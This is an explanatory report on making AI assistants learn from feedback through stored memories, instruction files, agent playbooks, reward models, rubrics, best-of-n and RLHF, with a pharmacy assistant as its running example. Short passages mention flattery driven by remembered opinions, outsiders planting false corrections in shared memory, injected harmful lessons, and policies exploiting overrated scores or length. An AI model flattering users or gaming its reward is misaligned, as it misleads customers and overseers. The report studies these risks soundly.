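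The model receives a question, states its understanding of it, and then answers. If there is a relevant stored correction, the model receives it along with the question. GPT-3 had not been trained to do this, so the researchers put worked examples of both cases in the prompt. In the examples with a correction, the stated understanding repeated the correction, which led the model to adopt it before answering. The method assumes that similar questions lead a given model to similar misunderstandings.

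Madaan and colleagues tested it on two kinds of word puzzle and two versions of a moral judgement task. On the word puzzles, they also tried filling the prompt with as many recent corrections as would fit, without selecting among them.

| Task | GPT-3 alone | With recent corrections, unselected | MemPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding synonyms, antonyms, homophones, definitions and example sentences | 37% | 80% | 98% |
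| Unscrambling words | 77% | 91% | 90% |
| Moral judgement, with one of ten categories as the correction | 48.3% | not tested | 60.0% |
| Moral judgement, with a written principle as the correction | 34.4% | not tested | 45.2% |

The word-puzzle scores measure how often GPT-3 interpreted the request correctly. When it did, its answer was almost always right. Selecting which corrections to include in the prompt helped a lot with word relations but not with unscrambling. Including corrections without selecting them cost about three times as much, however, because it made the prompts longer.

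A program simulated the user and took its corrections from the labels in the test data. The gains therefore come from accurate corrections, and real users' comments may help less. GPT-3 also misread requests that a current model would handle with little trouble, so the gains are a poor guide to how much memory would help today.

Retrieving the right feedback remains a problem because related situations can be described in very different words. Filling in a false time sheet and telling one's parents that one is studying while at a party both involve lying to someone in authority, but the descriptions share few words. On the task with written principles, ordinary similarity search scored 38.5%. The score reached 45.2% only when a separately trained model first guessed what correction the new question needed and the program searched for that correction.

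Madaan and colleagues examined a sample of cases from this task in which GPT-3's stated understanding did not match the reference. In about 30% of them, the understanding was right but worded differently. They attributed about a third of the sample, or nearly half of the real errors, to corrections that did not fit or fitted only partly. In one case, a person was pleased to find on Instagram that an old girlfriend had become less pretty. The memory supplied a correction about looking at someone's social media, and GPT-3 answered that the behaviour was good. The reference answer was that judging people by their looks is bad. As with the 34-year-old, the stored case had the same subject but a different point.

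### Who writes the text and whom it affects

Current systems differ mainly in who controls the stored text. Consumer assistants store information about one user, coding agents load instruction files that belong to a project, and some agents write and revise their own playbook of lessons.

| Form | Who writes it | Who can read it | Whom it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's memory | The user, by asking, or ChatGPT | The user, but not every detail | That user |
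| CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md files | Developers, sometimes with a model's help | Anyone with access to the project | Everyone who uses a compatible agent on the project |
| Claude Code's auto memory | Claude | The developer | Later sessions in the same copy of the project |
| An agent's playbook | A model | Whoever runs the agent | Everyone the agent serves |

A mistaken entry in ChatGPT's memory affects one person's answers, but the same entry in a playbook could affect every customer's. The pharmacy should therefore keep a customer's allergy in a memory that only that customer's conversations load, and put the rule about asking for allergies where every conversation loads it.

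According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can draw on saved memories, past chats, the user's standing instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail. It creates saved memories when the user asks for them and sometimes on its own. The information it takes from past chats can change over time, so OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* recommends saved memories for anything the user always wants ChatGPT to remember. An older version of the feature keeps a list of separate entries, while a newer one continually updates a broader summary.

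Users can correct the summary, but it may leave out details that ChatGPT still uses. ChatGPT can also list the sources of a personalised answer, but this list may be incomplete, so a mistaken detail could affect an answer without appearing in either place. To remove a saved memory fully, the user has to delete the memory, the chat it came from, and any copies in files or connected apps. The option "Don't mention this again" only makes ChatGPT less likely to bring the matter up.

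In ChatGPT for Healthcare, the newer memory is off by default. OpenAI tells customers not to enter protected health information when using it, because their health data agreement with OpenAI does not cover the feature. A US pharmacy should therefore not use it to remember patients' allergies.

Coding agents, which read and edit a project's code and run commands, load their instructions from text files. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes two ways to carry knowledge between sessions of Claude Code. People write CLAUDE.md files, and Claude keeps its own notes, called auto memory, based on the user's corrections and preferences. Claude Code loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of those notes when a session begins. Anthropic suggests adding a line to CLAUDE.md when Claude makes the same mistake a second time, or when a code review finds something Claude should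 have known about the project. Claude can still fail to follow that line. To block an action regardless of what Claude decides, Anthropic recommends a hook, a program that runs before the action and can stop it.

AGENTS.md files do the same job for many other agents, which find and load them in different ways. *Gemini CLI* looks for files named GEMINI.md and merges them from several places, as *Harness Engineering* (2026) describes. Mistral Vibe loads an AGENTS.md file in a subfolder only when the agent reads something there. Hermes searches for several file names in a fixed order and uses the first it finds. In a project with both an AGENTS.md and a CLAUDE.md file, Hermes would load AGENTS.md and miss a correction added only to CLAUDE.md. A team that uses more than one agent has to check that each of them receives the correction.

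### Playbooks that agents revise

In Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, the playbook is a list of short entries, each containing a strategy, a fact or a common mistake. Every entry has an identifier and counters for how often the model has marked it as helpful or harmful. The method, ACE for short, divides the work between three roles, which one model can play in turn:

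1. The Generator attempts a task and marks the entries that helped or misled it.
2. The Reflector studies the attempt and its outcome and extracts lessons.
3. The Curator turns the lessons into new entries, and an ordinary program adds them to the playbook and removes near-duplicates.

ACE adds entries one at a time because rewriting a whole memory can destroy it. Zhang and colleagues observed this with Dynamic Cheatsheet, an earlier method, on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated everyday apps. After 60 steps, the memory held 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model condensed the memory to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent had achieved with no memory. Zhang and colleagues call this context collapse. This is a single case, but a similar risk exists whenever a model has to rewrite a growing text in full. For example, it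 could shorten the pharmacist's entry about children under 12 to "take care with doses". ACE leaves the wording of old entries alone, but it also removes near-duplicates, and the program may treat two entries that differ only in an age limit as duplicates.

With DeepSeek-V3.1, ACE raised the average AppWorld score from 42.4% to 59.4%, compared with 46.4% for GEPA. It still reached 57.2% when the Reflector did not have the correct answers, because the agent could see whether its code had run. Labelling terms in financial reports provides no such feedback, and ACE raised accuracy on that task from 70.7% to 78.3% with the correct answers but only to 71.1% without them. When it had to learn while working through the test questions, without answers, accuracy dropped to 67.3%. In a test of medical diagnosis, which is closer to the pharmacy's work, ACE used 1,000 training cases and raised accuracy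 from 75.2% to 90.2%, compared with 76.4% for GEPA.

None of these lessons came from people's comments, but Zhang and colleagues did test the effect of bad lessons by instructing the Reflector to produce harmful ones at fixed intervals. Accuracy on the financial labels fell from the normal 78.3% to 76.1% with a harmful lesson at every fifth step, and to 66.7% with one at every step. Still, one wrong entry about a dose could harm a customer without visibly lowering the pharmacy's average score.

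The playbook also gives the model more to read on each task. On AppWorld, ACE used about 366,000 input tokens per task, compared with 172,000 for the agent without it. Much of this text repeats between calls, and providers charge less for text they have recently processed. In a test with GPT-5.1, this discount cut the cost of ACE's input by 82.6%.

### Tests on coding agents and robots

Instruction files have done less well than ACE. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested four combinations of coding agent and model on 300 tasks from well-known Python projects and 138 from less familiar ones. They compared agents with no instruction file to agents with one written by a model. On the less familiar projects, they also tested the developers' own files.

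Compared with having no file, model-written files lowered the success rate by 0.5 points on the first set and 2 points on the second, while developers' files raised it by 2.4 points. None of these differences was statistically significant, but developers' files did significantly better than model-written ones. Model-written files raised costs by 20% on the first set and 23% on the second, and developers' files raised them by up to 19%.

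The agents did follow the instructions. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, which explains much of the extra cost. Overviews of the project's folders did not help them reach the relevant files sooner. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend leaving out model-written files for now and limiting human-written ones to requirements that an agent would not find elsewhere in the project. They measured success by whether the code passed its tests, so a file that only made the code follow the team's conventions would not improve the score.

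Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, reached a similar result with newer models. Claude Code solved 53.3% of attempts without the project's AGENTS.md file and 55.6% with it, while Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, solved 58.8% without it and 56.9% with it. The study had at most 17 tasks per agent, and in Khatri's simulation, a study of that size detected even a 30-point effect only 57% of the time. His inspection of attempts that nearly succeeded is more informative. The agents had made engineering mistakes that no fact in the file would have prevented, such as building the right feature with a bug in it.

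One file, which warned that the project's full set of tests took more than 20 minutes, did seem to save time. With the warning in the prompt, Claude Code ran the full set 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7, and the average attempt took 34 minutes instead of 45. Khatri treats this result as exploratory because it comes from five tasks and he found the explanation afterward.

These results are consistent with each other if stored text helps mainly when it contains information the model could not easily work out. ACE's playbook for AppWorld contained details about unfamiliar apps, whereas a coding agent can learn most of what it needs by reading the code. A good pharmacist's correction about the chain's own procedures resembles the instruction to use uv, because the assistant could not have guessed it and anyone can check whether the assistant followed it.

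Experience can also fix a fault without improving the final result. In *JustRUA*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra control a simulated two-armed robot in 111 attempts covering 42 tasks. They compared their standard set-up with versions that added images from a successful attempt, a written record of that attempt, or a library of skills. A coding agent wrote the library and revised it over five rounds of practice.

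| Added to the prompt | Score out of 100 | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 38.0 | $4.94 |
| Images from a successful attempt | 39.9 | $5.11 |
| Written record of a successful attempt | 35.2 | $5.84 |
| Self-written skill library | 37.0 | $5.43 |

None of the additions clearly improved the score, and all of them raised the cost, even though the experience came from the same tasks the robot was tested on, which should have made it more useful. The additions did change the robot's behaviour. In a review of 42 attempts per version, the library reduced the number of times a gripper closed on nothing from 47 to 33, and the written record reduced dropped objects from 26 to 17. In one task, the robot had to flip a tile and push it into a row. With either kind of demonstration, it learned to pass the tile from one arm to the other, but then knocked over the row on the last push and scored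 zero.

Wang and colleagues point out that their library practised each task only once, while systems with clear gains practise far more. Their study also used no human comments. The study is a reason for the pharmacy to measure, after saving a correction, both whether the original complaint has become rarer and whether the answers have improved overall.

### Stale, contradictory and over-applied entries

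An entry can be right when written and wrong a year later. The pharmacy may change its opening hours or stop selling a product, but an old entry about either will still match new questions just as closely. The program can store a review date with each entry and stop retrieving it after that date until someone has confirmed it. Leaving out facts that change is safer still. An entry that tells the assistant to consult the current dosage table will outlast one that contains a number from it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends maintaining instruction files as carefully as a program's configuration. As an example of poor maintenance, it describes a guide to a library of skills that gave three different counts of them. This is only an anecdote, but a simple automatic check could find that kind of error.

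Like lines in a system prompt, entries from different people can contradict each other. One pharmacist may tell the assistant to recommend paracetamol first for a headache, and another may tell it to recommend nothing until the customer has listed their other medicines. MemPrompt avoided this problem by working with one user at a time, and Madaan and colleagues acknowledged that a shared memory would need a way to manage incompatible entries. Retrieval makes conflicts hard to spot, because small differences in a customer's wording may bring in one entry, the other or both. The assistant may then behave differently from one day to the next even though its memory hasn't changed. If it receives both entries, it may follow one without mentioning the conflict. It is best to check for conflicts before saving a new entry, when the program can retrieve the closest existing entries and ask a named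 person to decide which should stand.

Over-application is harder to prevent because the entry itself may be correct. A customer who once asked for short answers may get a short answer about a medicine that needs a long warning. Remembering a customer's opinions can also make an assistant more likely to flatter them, and outsiders can plant false corrections in a shared memory. Each entry should therefore record whom it applies to and under what conditions, and the reviewers should test it on questions that fall just outside those conditions. For the ibuprofen entry, they could ask about a boy of six, a boy of 13 and a man of 34, all described as "my son", and check that the entry changes only the answer about the six-year-old.

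## Training a reward model and using it to choose answers

The pharmacy's reviewers can recognise a cold reply more easily than they can write a rule against it. If they pick the better reply in enough pairs, a reward model trained on their choices can score replies that no reviewer has read.

### From pairs to a scorer

1. The assistant answers each of a set of real customer questions twice, and a reviewer picks the better reply.
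2. A program sets aside a fifth of the questions, with all their pairs, for testing.
3. Developers take a language model, replace the part that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single number, and train it on the remaining pairs until the chosen replies tend to score higher.
4. They count how often the model scores the chosen reply higher on the pairs it has not seen.
5. If the result is good enough, the pharmacy uses the scores.

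Small decisions in the first step affect every later step. Lambert warns that the opening words of an answer can sway judges disproportionately. He also asks whether the person who wrote a question should judge the answers to it, since people tend to favour answers that agree with them. Some pairs can be labelled without a judge. The assistant can answer once with the allergy rule in its prompt and once without, and a program can label the reply that follows the rule as better, provided the stored question includes the rule.

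Buying data from a vendor takes longer. A typical contract runs for about six weeks with weekly deliveries, and Lambert expects buyers to throw out more of the early batches while they and the vendor work out the instructions.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Most reward models that output a number rely on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If replies A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the chance that a judge prefers A is the logistic function of the difference:

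P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Training minimises the average of −ln P over the judges' choices. For one pair, this loss is ln(1 + e^−(r_chosen − r_rejected)).

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted chance that a reviewer prefers A is 0.69. The loss is 0.37 if the reviewer chooses A and 1.17 if the reviewer chooses B. Training then adjusts the two scores to favor the reviewer's choice. The gradient of the loss for each score is equal in size to the predicted probability of the other outcome, which is 0.31 if the reviewer chose A and 0.69 if the reviewer chose B.

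The probability and the loss depend only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 11.2 and 10.4 would give the same results, so a score of 1.2 means nothing by itself. Both replies in a pair answer the same question, so training doesn't determine how a score for a reply about sun cream compares with one for a reply about insulin.

The formula assumes that each reply has a single underlying value and that judges differ only by chance. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), each judge adds a personal bias to the value of each reply and picks the reply with the higher total. The formula follows if the biases are independent and all come from the same Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on one side. The assumption can be checked because it implies, for example, that if A beats B 69% of the time and B beats C 69% of the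 time, A must beat C 83% of the time.

### When judges disagree for good reasons

This model fits the same scores to a 60–40 split whether people find the two replies almost equally good or 60% strongly prefer one and 40% strongly prefer the other. In both cases, it treats the replies as almost equally good.

Real disagreements are often of that sort. *Diverging Preferences* examined samples from two datasets and traced 38% and 44% of the disagreements at least partly to the length of the answers, and only 14% and 24% to errors in them. Reward models favored one answer almost as strongly when judges disagreed as when they agreed. One strong public model gave its preferred answer an average 84% chance of winning where judges agreed on a winner, and 76% where most of them had called a tie. Training on every judge's label instead of the majority's did not solve the problem.

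*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that, in an idealised case, a scorer trained on such data with the Bradley-Terry model ranks answers by their Borda count. The proof assumes unlimited data and pairs drawn evenly from all the answers. The Borda count is an old voting rule that ranks each option by how often it beats the others on average.

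In a hypothetical example, 55% of the pharmacy's customers like a plain reply best, then a balanced one, then an effusive one. The other 45% like the balanced reply best, then the effusive one, then the plain one.

| Reply | Wins against plain | Wins against balanced | Wins against effusive | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Balanced | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
| Effusive | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

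The balanced reply gets the highest score, although a majority prefers the plain one. If the pharmacy had left effusive replies out of the comparison, the plain reply would have come first. So the ranking depends partly on which replies the pharmacy compared.

For tone, this may be a good outcome. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the Borda winner as a compromise that no group strongly objects to. The outcome is worse when a minority has much more at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot with mostly well-off users, who would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. Training on users' choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which helps most users a little but harms the poorer ones a lot. The pharmacy could have the same problem, because most of its customers have no drug allergies and many may prefer a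 reply that doesn't ask about them.

One remedy is a scorer that predicts a range of scores for each answer, with a wide range indicating disagreement. This doesn't determine whose preference should count, so *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024) argues for stating the context of each judgement. The pharmacy could specify to both the reviewer and the scorer that the customer is a worried parent. An apparent disagreement about warmth might then become two consistent preferences that apply in different contexts.

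### Scorers that write a judgement first

Some reward models output only a number, with no explanation. A generative reward model is a language model that writes an assessment of the answers before giving its verdict. A reviewer can read the assessment, but the model has to generate perhaps hundreds of tokens for every judgement, while a model that outputs only a number just processes the answers.

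The written reason may be bad even when the verdict is right. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example similar to the complaint about cold tone. Someone writes that their presentation went terribly. One reply sympathises and offers a few bulleted suggestions, and the other explains the role of the amygdala and recommends more practice. The model correctly picked the sympathetic reply, but its reason was that the bullets were easy to scan. Training the pharmacy's assistant with such a judge could produce more bullet points without making its replies warmer.

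Lai and colleagues compared two judges with almost equal accuracy on a set of human preferences, 74.7% and 74.1%. The slightly more accurate judge gave unsound reasons for 59% of its correct verdicts, and the other did so for 40%. When they used each judge to train the same small model, the first judge made the model's answers worse on independent tests, even as its own scores for them rose. Across all their judges, the results of training had a correlation of 0.92 with the share of verdicts that were right for a sound reason, but only 0.38 with accuracy on one benchmark.

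Those correlations come from a few judges with similar accuracies, which makes it hard to detect whether accuracy predicts anything. Gemini 3 Pro also wrote the reference reasons and decided which reasons matched them, although Lai and colleagues checked its decisions against people's. The exact figures are therefore unreliable, but these limitations don't easily explain why the two judges with equal accuracy had opposite results.

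Lai and colleagues then trained judges by rewarding them only when both the verdict and the reason were right. A model trained with their larger judge averaged 61.7 on eight tests, compared with 59.4 with a judge rewarded for verdicts alone and 53.9 before training. *EnGRICH* (2026) checks reasons point by point. One model lists up to five decisive points about a pair of answers, and another looks for them in the written judgement after the verdict has been removed. The pharmacy's comments could supply such points directly, since "it never asked about allergies" is already a reason.

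### Turning "cold" into a rubric

A rubric breaks the judgement into criteria that a person or model can check one at a time. In the usual form, which *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) sets out, the reward is a weighted sum:

r(x, y) = w₁·s₁(x, y) + w₂·s₂(x, y) + …

where s is the score on one criterion and w is its weight. To build a rubric for tone, the pharmacy's reviewers can take the comments that call a reply cold and ask what each one objected to.

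| Comment | Criterion, answered yes or no | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| "She said her baby was screaming and it opened with the dosage" | Does the reply acknowledge the customer's situation before it gives instructions? | 3 |
| "Made him feel stupid for asking" | Is the reply free of wording that blames the customer for not knowing? | 2 |
| "Reads like the leaflet" | Does the reply explain its medical terms in everyday words? | 1 |
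| "Told her to see a doctor and that was that" | If the reply sends the customer elsewhere, does it give a reason? | 1 |

"Does the reply contain the word 'sorry'?" would be easier to check, but a reply can contain the word and still be cold.

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives useful rules for writing criteria. Each criterion should test one thing and have a yes-or-no answer. The writers should see only the request, not the candidate answers, so that they don't invent reasons for a favourite. Two people draft criteria independently, and a senior reviewer keeps those they agree on. Most of the resulting rubrics had four to six criteria.

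Adding up points loses information. A reply that only acknowledges the customer's situation scores 3, and so does one that avoids blame and explains its terms but ignores the screaming baby. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Shahriari, Som and Song, 2026) addresses this by treating the pattern of yes and no answers as evidence about overall quality, much as an examiner might give more weight to questions that separate strong candidates from weak ones. The method also saves money by checking only some of the criteria, since checking all of them takes more requests to a judge as the rubric grows. With half the criteria checked, the trained model scored within 0.1 points of one trained with a standard method and the full rubric.

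It is better to have a program reject any reply with a wrong dose before the other scores are added up. If the dose were part of the sum, a warm reply with the wrong dose might beat a correct but colder one. Zhang and colleagues found that judge models often let other strengths make up for a missed requirement, even when the requirement was stated. One judge wrote that an answer lacked the complete code the rubric required, then chose it anyway for its better explanation.

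They also measured how much depends on who writes the rubric. Their 1,147 pairs are deliberately hard, with many of the worse answers longer, better formatted or more confident in tone. Three scorers that output a number picked the better answer 47% to 50% of the time, no better than a coin toss, and three trained to write a judgement managed 45% to 51%. General language models acting as judges did far better with rubrics written by people:

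| Judge | No rubric | Rubric written by the judge | Rubric written by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

More computing did not close the gap. Gemini 3 Flash reached about 57% however many rubrics it wrote, but 75.4% with only two criteria from a human rubric. The models tended to overlook information missing from a request. When someone asked what 120,000 in savings would be worth after 30 years, the human rubric rewarded a reply that asked for the interest rate, while the model's rubric rewarded one that assumed 3% and calculated the total. Likewise, if a parent asks how much ibuprofen a child can take but doesn't give the child's age, a good reply would ask for it.

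A bad rubric can make a judge less accurate than it would be with no rubric. In *C2* (2026), rubrics that GPT-5 rated highly raised one judge's accuracy by 13.6 points to 74.7%, and poorly rated ones lowered it to 49.3%. GPT-5 rated them partly by how well they separated the preferred answer from the other, so some of this difference comes from how the rubrics were sorted. The gap in *RubricBench* may also be smaller for the pharmacy, because the benchmark's annotators wrote a new rubric for each request, while the pharmacy would apply one rubric for tone to thousands. Still, a few criteria drawn from reviewers' comments look like a better choice than a long list from a model.

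### Best-of-n

Once the pharmacy has a scorer, it can use best-of-n and show each customer the highest-scoring of n replies. If 30% of single replies include a question about allergies, at least one of four will include it 76% of the time, and a good scorer will pick that reply. If only 1% include the question, at least one of four will include it 4% of the time. Best-of-n can make a reply at most n times as likely as in a single draw, and it can't produce a reply that the policy never gives.

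KL divergence measures how far this selection moves the policy. It is the average, over the replies customers now see, of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one. To calculate it, rank all possible replies by score and let u be the share of the policy's replies that score no higher than a given one. For a single random reply, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so its density is 1. All n replies fall below u with probability uⁿ, so the density for the best of them is n·uⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is then

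∫₀¹ n·uⁿ⁻¹ · ln(n·uⁿ⁻¹) du = ln n + (n − 1)·(−1/n) = ln n − (n − 1)/n

where −1/n is the average of ln u for the best reply.

This formula is an upper bound on the divergence, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. Several earlier papers had treated it as exact. The calculation assumes that each value of u corresponds to a different reply, but a short reply such as "Yes" may appear several times among the n. Many values of u then correspond to the same reply, and merging them can only reduce the divergence. If a policy has just two equally likely replies, the true divergence is 0.46 nats at n = 4 and never exceeds 0.69, while the formula grows without limit. For long replies, which hardly ever repeat word for word, the formula is close to exact.

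Beirami and colleagues also show that the selected reply beats a single fresh one in the scorer's ranking at most n/(n + 1) of the time. The fresh reply is as likely as any of the other n to rank highest, so it wins at least 1/(n + 1) of the time.

| Replies per question | Bound on KL divergence, in nats | Highest possible win rate | Tokens through the assistant per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 40 million |
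| 4 | 0.64 | 80% | 160 million |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94% | 640 million |
| 405 | 5.0 | 99.8% | 16.2 billion |

The last row is the upper end of the range tested in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026). Each further nat requires almost three times as many replies, and selection that hard can begin to favour replies the scorer overrates over better ones.

The token counts include rereading the question for every reply. A system that reads it once and reuses the result would process fewer tokens. The scorer also has to read all the replies, though it can be a much smaller model. Customers wait longer too, because the program can't show the first word until it has scored every reply. The pharmacy could limit the extra computation by using best-of-4 only for questions about doses.

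### Filtering and flagging

A reward model can also sort answers that already exist. The pharmacy might use it to find good replies to use as worked examples in the prompt, or to drop poor ones from a training set. The pharmacy might also send the lowest-scoring 1% of each month's replies, about 1,000, to a pharmacist.

Bradley-Terry scores are not comparable across questions, so a single cut-off might flag every reply about insulin and none about sun cream. The pharmacy can instead score several replies to the same question and flag the one it sent if it scores well below the others. This takes as much computation as best-of-n, so it makes sense for a sample of traffic rather than all of it. The pharmacist should also read some unflagged replies to look for problems the scorer misses.

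### How well test scores predict usefulness

*RewardBench* (2024) was the first widely used test of reward models. Each item has a question, a better answer and a worse one, and the model passes if it scores the better answer higher. The test became less useful as models improved. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top models, those with higher *RewardBench* scores tended to give worse results in RLHF.

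*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the task harder. In most of its 1,865 items, the model must pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing gets 25%. These items cover factual accuracy, following precise instructions, mathematics, safety and keeping to the question. In a sixth group, several answers are equally good, as when the question asks for a colour of the rainbow, and a model is penalised for strongly favouring one of them. Reward models scored about 20 points lower than on the first RewardBench. The best model averaged 84.1%, but scored only 66.3% on following precise instructions.

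The new scores are informative for best-of-n. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers to questions from seven other tests, and the results correlated with the benchmark scores at 0.87. However, one small model wrote all the answers, and the reward models ranged from poor to excellent, so the benchmark may help less when choosing between two good ones.

For RLHF, the benchmark scores are mostly useful for ruling out bad reward models. Malik and colleagues trained the same policy with 17 reward models. Those that scored anywhere from 49.8% to 68.5% gave similarly good results, as long as they were built from the same line of models as the policy. Reward models from a different line often did badly, even with top scores. Malik and colleagues therefore advise copying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model, starting from one's own policy, instead of downloading the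 top scorer. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) also found benchmark scores useful but unreliable. In its experiments, training with a reward model of 7 billion weights tended to raise the policy's reward scores by making its answers longer, while answer length stayed much steadier with a reward model of 72 billion.

Personal taste is even harder to test for. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) was built for preferences that differ from user to user, but its ranking of reward models had a rank correlation of only 0.26 with their ranking in best-of-n and 0.37 with their ranking in RLHF. Two older test sets did worse, with correlations of 0.14 or below.

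So the pharmacy needs its own test, and it has to account for how consistent its reviewers are when it reads the result. If one label in five is wrong, a perfect scorer will match only 80% of the labels, and a scorer that is right 90% of the time will match 74%. These two scorers would be hard to tell apart with 200 held-out pairs, because a result near 75% has a standard error of 3 points. A more direct check is to run best-of-4 on a few hundred new questions and have reviewers blindly compare each winner with a single ordinary reply. A win rate near 50% would mean the scorer adds nothing. The most that best-of-4 could achieve is 80%, if the reviewers ranked replies exactly as the scorer does.

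## Training the language model on the reward

With best-of-n, the pharmacy has to generate and score several replies to every question. RLHF uses the same scores to change the language model's weights, so that a single reply is more likely to be good.

### The training loop

1. Developers start from a model that can already answer questions, usually because they have fine-tuned it on good answers. They keep an unchanged copy, the reference model.
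2. The policy answers a batch of customer questions, often several times each.
3. The reward model, which the developers have fitted to the reviewers' choices, scores each complete answer.
4. A training program adjusts the weights slightly so that high-scoring answers become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. It then returns to step 2 with a new batch.
5. Every so often, reviewers compare the new policy's replies with the reference model's, on questions kept out of the training.
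6. Reviewers also label pairs of replies from the new policy. The developers update the reward model with these labels and go back to step 2.

Without new labels, the reward model would soon have to score kinds of replies that no reviewer has judged, such as replies twice as long as earlier ones.

Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to predict each next token of a given answer. Lambert explains that RLHF instead scores the whole answer, so the model can use any wording that scores well, and it also learns which answers to avoid. He thinks this is why RLHF generalizes to new subjects far better than supervised fine-tuning. But RLHF costs more and needs a strong starting model.

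### The objective and its solution

The policy should earn high scores without moving too far from the reference model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write this as one quantity to maximise:

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

Here E[r(x, y)] is the average reward of the policy's own answers, π_ref is the reference model, and β is a positive number that the developers choose. The KL penalty keeps the policy's answers close to the kinds on which the reward model is accurate. It also stops the policy from converging on a single high-scoring answer.

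Exactly one policy maximises this quantity:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible answers. Dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a customer is wrong about a dose, and the assistant has only two possible replies. The reference model agrees with the customer with probability 0.8 and corrects the dose with probability 0.2. The reward is 0 for agreeing and 1 for correcting, and β is 0.5. Agreeing has a weight of 0.8 · e⁰ = 0.8, and correcting has a weight of 0.2 · e² = 1.48. Dividing each weight by their sum, 2.28, gives a probability of 0.35 for agreeing and 0.65 for correcting.

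| β | Probability of agreeing | Probability of correcting | KL divergence, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| 0.1 | 0.0002 | 0.9998 | 1.61 |

With β at 0.5, a policy that always corrected the dose would earn an average reward of 1 but incur a penalty of 0.80, for a total of 0.20, which is no better than leaving the reference model alone. The best policy corrects the dose 65% of the time and reaches 0.41. It stops at 65% even when correcting is plainly right because the formula doesn't account for how reliable the reward is. Developers can choose a small β when the reward comes from a dosage table and a larger one when it is a reward model's estimate of tone.

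Adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a question doesn't change their probabilities, because Z grows by the same factor as each answer's weight. So it doesn't matter here that Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero. An answer that the reference model never gives keeps a probability of zero, however high its reward. OpenAI's customer guide *Reinforcement fine-tuning* gives the practical version of this limit, which is that this kind of training can't improve a model at a task if the model never succeeds at it.

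### PPO

Nobody can calculate Z in practice, because it is a sum over every possible reply. Training instead moves the policy toward the solution in small steps, using replies the policy generates.

For years the standard method was proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Developers first subtract each answer's share of the penalty from its reward, which gives r(x, y) − β · ln(π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)). For example, if β is 0.1 and the policy is four times as likely as the reference model to give an answer that scores 0.9, the adjusted reward is 0.9 − 0.1 · ln 4 ≈ 0.76.

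PPO then compares 0.76 with the reward that another model, the critic, predicts for that question. The advantage is the actual reward minus the predicted one, so it is positive when the answer scores better than predicted. Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative one less likely. PPO also limits how much each batch of answers can change the policy. The developers have to run the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the critic together, which is part of why Rafailov and colleagues call RLHF complex and often unstable.

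### GRPO

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, does without the critic. The policy answers the same question several times, and the program compares each reward with the others in the group. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) defines the advantage of answer i as

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the assistant writes four replies to a worried parent, and the reward model scores them 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8. The scores have a mean of 0.5 and a population standard deviation of 0.212. Subtracting the mean from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Training makes the first reply less likely and the last more likely, while the two average replies have no effect.

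Every token in a reply gets that reply's advantage, so GRPO does not know which sentence earned the reward. For each token, let ρ be its probability under the policy being trained, divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the reply. Training raises the average over all tokens of

min(ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

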